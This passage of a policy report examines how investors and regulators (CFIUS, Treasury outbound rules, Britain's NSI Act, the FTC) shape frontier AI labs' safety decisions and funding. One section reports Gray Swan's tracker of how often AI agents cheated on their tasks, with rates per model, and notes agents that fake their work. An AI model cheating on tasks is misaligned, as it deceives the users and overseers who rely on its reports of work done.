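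The wider market explains only a small part of that gain. Even if Anthropic's shares normally moved twice as much as the Nasdaq, the index's 1.45% rise would account for only about three of the sixteen percentage points. But it was the company's seventh day of trading, so nobody knows how much its shares normally move. They had gained almost 11% in the previous session, before any delay was announced.

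Rumours about revenue could explain much of the rest. 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026) attributes the morning's rise to talk that Anthropic's annual recurring revenue had beaten expectations in November. The analyst Jeff Pu expected that revenue to grow about 10% in the month, from $81 billion at the end of October. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic's AI had found new ways to defeat encryption, but the company didn't confirm them and some experts dismissed them. Traders were also waiting for a cybersecurity announcement.

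The delay could have pushed the price either way. If the good news alone would have raised the shares by 20%, the delay cost shareholders about four percentage points. If it would have raised them by 10%, shareholders welcomed the delay. Some might have welcomed it because safer models make a disastrous accident or a harsh law less likely. They may also have thought that the rules Amodei proposed for every lab would protect Anthropic's lead.

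The analysts' comments are more informative than the share price. Ygal Arounian of Wedbush expected no material effect on revenue and thought investors already allowed for short delays, given Anthropic's history, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026). He said this could change if the delays grew longer. On his view, investors expected caution to cost Anthropic little and weren't rewarding the company for it.

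Forecasters who worry about dangerous AI also thought the delay was small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run and not its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods in the meantime, and the postponed model will benefit from what they learn.

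Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the delay very substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since Amodei compares the delay with Anthropic's lead over its rivals, while Lifland considers when dangerous systems will arrive. A lab can lose a good part of its lead with little effect on that date. Lifland expects more from another Anthropic measure, a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. His median forecast is that following this rule throughout a period of very rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

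The Anthropic and OpenAI decisions are both evidence against the strong claim that investors won't let labs slow down. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because neither lab has yet announced a delay that was clearly expensive, and Anthropic's outside shareholders didn't have the votes to block its decision.

### Do labs with different owners have different safety records?

If investors make labs less careful, the labs that depend on them most should have worse safety records. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group SaferAI, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a company will find and limit catastrophic risks. They used 65 criteria, drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian lab that sells mainly to businesses, scored lowest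 at 8%.

The best and worst scores both went to startups that depended on outside investors, so outside money alone evidently doesn't determine how good a framework is. All twelve companies scored poorly, and even a company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would have scored only 54%. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic described an executive risk officer's job in detail.

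These scores measure what companies promise in writing, not how well they keep those promises. They are also a year old, and Anthropic has since replaced the policy its score was based on. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, looks at a wider range of practices in its *AI Safety Index*, but the winter 2025 edition is just as old.

In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often AI agents cheated on their tasks across 25 scenarios.

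| Lab | Who controls it now | Future of Life Institute's grade, winter 2025 | Gray Swan's cheating rate, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation | C+ | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Anthropic | Its founders and an independent trust | C+ | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, a listed company | C | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) and 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX | D | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

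A lab's cheating rate depends heavily on which model the testers chose. Google's two models have the same owner, but their rates differ by almost 55 percentage points, more than the gap between OpenAI's model and xAI's. Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from an earlier generation than Gemini 4 Neon. A comparison of one model from each lab could therefore reflect the models' age and size more than the labs' ownership, so it is weak evidence that the two labs with unusual legal structures are the safest or that the one Musk controls is the most careless.

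Four labs are also too few to show whether investors' power is linked to safety. Four labs can be ordered in 24 ways, so a ranking by outside investors' power would match a safety ranking exactly by chance about once in 24 tries. There are several reasonable ways to rank investors' power and several safety measures to choose from, so anyone who tries enough combinations will probably find a match.

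Even if a lab's approach to safety does correlate with who funds it, the investors might not be the cause. Anthropic's founders cared about AI risk before they had investors, and they chose the company's legal structure, early investors and safety policies. Their concern about risk could explain all three choices. Musk likewise chose both his investors and how freely Grok would answer.

The cheating rates may also reflect commercial pressure more than concern about catastrophe. OpenAI needs investors' money more urgently than Anthropic does, yet its model cheated least, perhaps because customers dislike agents that fake their work.

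Following one lab as its investors change would be more informative. There will be a chance to do this in January, when Anthropic has to decide whether to start the postponed training run. Waiting several more months would test whether shareholders accept a delay that Wedbush's analyst thinks could affect revenue.

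## How do governments screen and steer this funding?

Governments mostly act when an investor buys shares in a company, checking whether the purchase threatens national security or competition. No government agency had a say later, when OpenAI's investors pressed it to take Sam Altman back in 2023. The US security check falls to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments and White House offices chaired by the Treasury.

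### How CFIUS reviews a deal

CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. Under the official definition, eCFR's *Control*, an investor has control if a majority or dominant minority stake, board seats, a special share or a contract gives it the power to decide important matters.

Under a 2020 rule in the Federal Register, CFIUS can also review some much smaller investments in businesses that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A frontier lab probably qualifies through its data alone, since millions of people tell chatbots about their health. The investment must also give the foreign investor at least one of three things, which FindLaw's *Covered investment* sets out:

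- technical information that the business has not made public
- a seat on the board, or the right to observe its meetings or nominate a member
- a part in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, beyond voting its shares

Most filings are voluntary, but eCFR's *Mandatory declarations* describes two main exceptions. In practice, the first applies when a single foreign government holds at least 49% of an investor that is buying at least 25% of the votes in one of these sensitive businesses. The second applies to a stake of any size if the business makes critical technology that it would need a licence to export to the investor's country, and the investor gets control or one of the three rights. In both cases the parties must file at least 30 days before the deal closes.

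The parties to a deal can submit a short declaration to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which has 30 days to answer, or a full notice, which starts a 45-day review. CFIUS can then investigate for another 45 days, and normally does so if a foreign government would gain control. In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS says it cleared 67% of deals in the first stage, not counting days when a lapse in government funding paused its deadlines.

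If CFIUS finds a risk, it can impose conditions, such as keeping the investor away from technical information. If no condition would be enough, it can refer the deal to the President. The President then has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal or order the investor to sell, and must announce the decision. Once CFIUS has cleared a deal, it generally can't reopen the review unless the parties misled it or broke a condition. But it can review a deal that nobody filed even after the money has changed hands.

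### A Gulf fund buys 3% of a lab

Suppose a fund wholly owned by a Gulf government pays $15 billion for 3% of an American lab worth $500 billion. It gets ordinary shares and regular financial statements. CFIUS generally can't review the purchase, because the fund has no control and financial statements are not technical information.

If the lab also lets the fund send an observer to board meetings, that right alone allows CFIUS to review the investment. The regulations give a similar example, in which a foreign company buys 4% of a sensitive business and gets the right to observe its board.

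| What the fund gets | Can CFIUS review it? | Must the parties file? |
|---|---|---|
| 3% and accounts | Generally no | No |
| 3% and an observer seat | Yes | Only if the lab makes critical technology that needs an export licence for the fund's country |
| 25% and an observer seat | Yes | Yes, because the fund belongs to a government |

If the fund bought its 3% passively and the lab offered it the seat two years later, the change in its rights could also lead to a review.

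A $15 billion stake can therefore escape review while a $5 million stake with an observer seat does not. That makes sense for preventing espionage, because investing alone doesn't let anyone see how a model works, but it makes less sense for limiting influence. Amodei worried in 2025 that investors gain soft power when a lab hopes for more of their money, and a passive fund with $15 billion invested has a lot of that power.

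The same test applies to foreigners who invest through a fund. In another official example (eCFR), a foreign investor sits on a fund's advisory board but gets no technical information, board rights or say in decisions at the company the fund buys into. CFIUS can't review that investor's indirect stake, but it can ask who such investors are when it reviews the fund's own purchase. According to the law firm Covington (2023), it often does so, even if the fund has promised them confidentiality, and it may also ask what governance rights they hold. This would matter for MGX, which invests other institutions' money as well as Abu Dhabi's, but only if one of its deals came under review.

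### What is known about reviews of AI companies

No CFIUS review of an investment in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI is publicly known. That is weak evidence that none took place, because the law requires CFIUS to keep even the existence of a filing confidential. MGX may have kept its stakes passive, which would exempt them from review, or CFIUS may have cleared them without announcing it.

The nearest known cases involve chip companies. Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, was a lead investor in a $25 million round for the chip startup Rain AI in 2022. CFIUS later told the fund to sell its stake, according to Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023). Abu Dhabi's G42 was allowed to invest in Cerebras, an Nvidia competitor. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee complain that CFIUS approved that investment despite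 fears that the UAE was passing American AI technology to China. Cerebras had meanwhile changed the deal so that G42 would get nonvoting shares. The two cases show that CFIUS can undo a small deal after it closes, and that investors can give up rights to make a deal easier to approve.

Some companies go further than CFIUS requires. The Business Times reported in June 2026 that SpaceX and some other American AI companies were keeping Chinese investors out of their stock-market listings (*China investors being shut out as some American AI firms*). A small purchase of listed shares would rarely fall under CFIUS review, so the companies were probably protecting their standing in Washington.

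### A faster route for favoured investors

The Trump administration wants foreign money and has promised investors from friendly countries quicker reviews. The Treasury announced a Known Investor Program in May 2025 and has since tested it on a confidential group of investors who file often. They answer a long questionnaire in advance, so CFIUS can focus on the terms of each later deal. Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official in charge, called this "super deep due diligence" in The National's *US expects to roll out fast track foreign investment programme next year* (2026). He expected the programme to open early in 2027. It won't formally shorten the review deadlines, and CFIUS says the programme won't change which deals it has the power to review.

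The Treasury has not limited the CFIUS Known Investor Program to named countries. Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) reports that the criteria the Treasury proposed in February 2026 cover an investor's history with CFIUS and its ties to adversary countries. Those ties include owners, staff and suppliers, according to Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program*. A Gulf fund could therefore qualify if it limited its ties to China. The Senate staff say the UAE had long lobbied for faster approvals.

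The programme's main risk is that a trusted investor may have backers whom CFIUS would not trust. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* gives the example of a German drug company that tried to buy another German company with American operations. CFIUS flagged the deal because the buyer belonged to a Chinese investment firm. A thorough questionnaire should reveal such a parent company, but a fund's backers can change after the fund has completed it.

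The fast track probably matters less for AI labs than its publicity implies. An investor that takes only passive stakes doesn't need CFIUS's approval. It also builds no history of filings, so it may find it harder to qualify for the fast track if it later wants a board seat.

### American money in Chinese AI

The United States also limits what its own investors may fund abroad. Since 2 January 2025, the Treasury's outbound programme has banned Americans from making some investments in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology, and has required them to report others. Americans may not invest in a Chinese company that develops an AI model for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or that trains any model using more than 10²⁵ computing operations. They must report deals involving some less powerful models.

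Enforcement has been light. US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in the first 21 months. The Treasury issued the program's first penalty in October 2026, fining Amidi, the parent of the startup investor Plug and Play, $200,000. *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026) says Amidi hadn't reported that a Chinese fund it controlled had put about $92,000 into a robotics company. A fine of more than twice the investment should at least persuade other small investors to file.

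Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025, and on 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed much stricter regulations. They would ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* explains that the Treasury wants to drop the computing thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for any single threshold to identify the advanced models. The new rules would also cover companies that move their headquarters out of China but keep their main business there.

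The public can comment until 7 December, and the final rules are due by 13 March 2027. Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) notes that the new rules would not apply to past deals and that the existing rules stay in force until then.

The proposed ban has a large gap. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) reports that the ban would apply only above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases. An American fund could not join a private funding round at Moonshot but could generally buy MiniMax's shares in Hong Kong. The Treasury's reasoning partly justifies this exclusion, because the department worries about the expertise and contacts that come with American money, and buyers of listed shares provide neither. But a high share price still makes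 it cheaper for a Chinese lab to raise more money.

The ban also can't stop investors from other countries. *Thicker Than Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, 2025) reports that Aramco's Prosperity7 became the only foreign investor in the Chinese lab Zhipu in May 2024. CFIUS had earlier made the same fund sell its stake in Rain AI, an American chip startup.

### Britain's approach

Britain's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, applies to all buyers, including British ones. A buyer must get approval before it takes more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive fields, including parts of AI. A purchase made without that approval is legally void. Ministers can also examine smaller stakes that give "material influence" over a company's policy, generally up to five years after the purchase.

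British rules are looser than American ones on small stakes. The hypothetical Gulf fund would not have to notify anyone in Britain about a 3% stake, and an observer seat probably wouldn't give it material influence. But the British rules would cover a British or American billionaire who bought 30% of a British lab, whereas CFIUS has no power over American buyers. Those buyers include the investors with the most leverage over American labs, among them Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

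### Competition law

In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over details of their partnerships. Its staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*.

The staff found that the cloud companies had received large stakes in the labs and, in some cases, a share of their revenue. The contracts also gave the cloud companies some rights to be consulted, some control over the labs' decisions, and exclusivity of varying scope. The labs had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services. In exchange, they got cheaper computing, and the cloud companies got technical and financial information that other firms could not obtain. The staff warned that these arrangements could make it harder for labs to change suppliers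 and for competitors to get chips and engineers, but did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

No FTC case against any of these partnerships is publicly known. Press reports in late 2024 said the FTC was investigating Microsoft more broadly, including its cloud and AI businesses, but that investigation has produced no public result. Britain's competition authority decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had influenced OpenAI since 2019 without gaining control, so it could not investigate the partnership as a merger.

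AI labs' partnerships have become less exclusive, mainly because OpenAI renegotiated its contracts with Microsoft in 2025 and 2026. The labs' need for computing power seems to have done more than regulators to open up these partnerships.

American merger law has a gap similar to CFIUS's. Companies must report large purchases of voting shares in advance, but generally not purchases of shares that can't elect directors, like those Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic. The FTC can still sue over an unreported purchase that harms competition, but it may have to learn of the purchase on its own.

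### The question nobody asks

Google's revenue targets give Anthropic a reason not to withdraw a popular model. CFIUS can't examine the targets because Google is American, and the outbound investment rules don't apply because Anthropic is American too. The FTC could object if the targets harmed competition, but targets that push a lab to move faster may increase competition. None of these agencies is responsible for checking whether funding terms make a lab less careful.

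The closest exception is OpenAI, where two attorneys general won safety conditions because a charity was giving up assets. Neither official had general power over AI funding, and Anthropic and xAI never needed their consent.

Governments can mostly make up for this gap by regulating dangerous models directly. If a lab must pass a test before releasing a model, the requirement applies whoever its investors are. Direct rules would also cover a reckless founder with patient investors, which a review of funding terms would miss. But no test catches everything, and a lab with billions at stake has more reason to look for the easiest way to pass.

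A government could also try to steer labs by owning part of them. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that Altman had raised the idea of leading AI companies giving American state funds 5% of their equity. In principle, a government has more reason for caution than other shareholders. In the earlier example of a $4 billion delay, a 5% owner loses $0.2 billion. If taxpayers would bear even a tenth of the $1,000 billion disaster, cutting the risk from 2% to 1% saves the government an average of $1 billion. But a government that wants revenue, or a lead over China, might not do that calculation. It would also profit from companies it is supposed to regulate.

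### Would disclosure help?

A more modest remedy is to make labs publish who their investors are and what rights they have. Biddle (2026) challenged the present secrecy in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, criticising an Anthropic policy paper on the dangers of authoritarian AI for not mentioning Abu Dhabi's stake in the company. This is only partly fair, since Anthropic had named the Abu Dhabi investor, MGX, in its funding announcements. But it had not said how much MGX owned or what rights came with the shares.

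A disclosure rule could require large labs, listed or not, to report each significant investor, any board or information rights, any vetoes, and any condition that must be met before promised money arrives. A rule that covered only stakes of 5% or more would have missed even the $10 billion that Emirati funds discussed putting into OpenAI. A threshold in dollars would work better, with no minimum for investors who have special rights. Labs would also have to identify the people behind special-purpose vehicles, which is the hardest part.

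For the biggest labs, cost is the weakest objection to the rule. If the paperwork cost $5 million a year, that would be less than 0.05% of the $11 billion OpenAI raised in November. The same expense would be a heavy burden for a startup that had raised $20 million, so the rule should exempt small companies.

Confidentiality is a better objection, because a rival that knew Anthropic needed a certain revenue by March to collect Google's money could cut its prices in February. A lab could publish the type of condition and give the figure only to a regulator. Anthropic already does roughly this with Google's targets in its stock-market filings. CFIUS also collects investors' names in confidence, so a government office could plausibly keep such a register.

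The third objection is that some investors would put their money elsewhere rather than be named. Anthropic completed a record listing after disclosing far more than any other frontier startup had, so disclosure evidently doesn't deter most investors. But Anthropic had more willing buyers than it needed. If a disclosure rule had driven even one large fund out of OpenAI's autumn round, the company might have become more dependent on those that stayed.

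A register of contract terms would also miss informal pressure, such as the phone call Amazon's chief executive reportedly made to Amodei during the Pentagon dispute.
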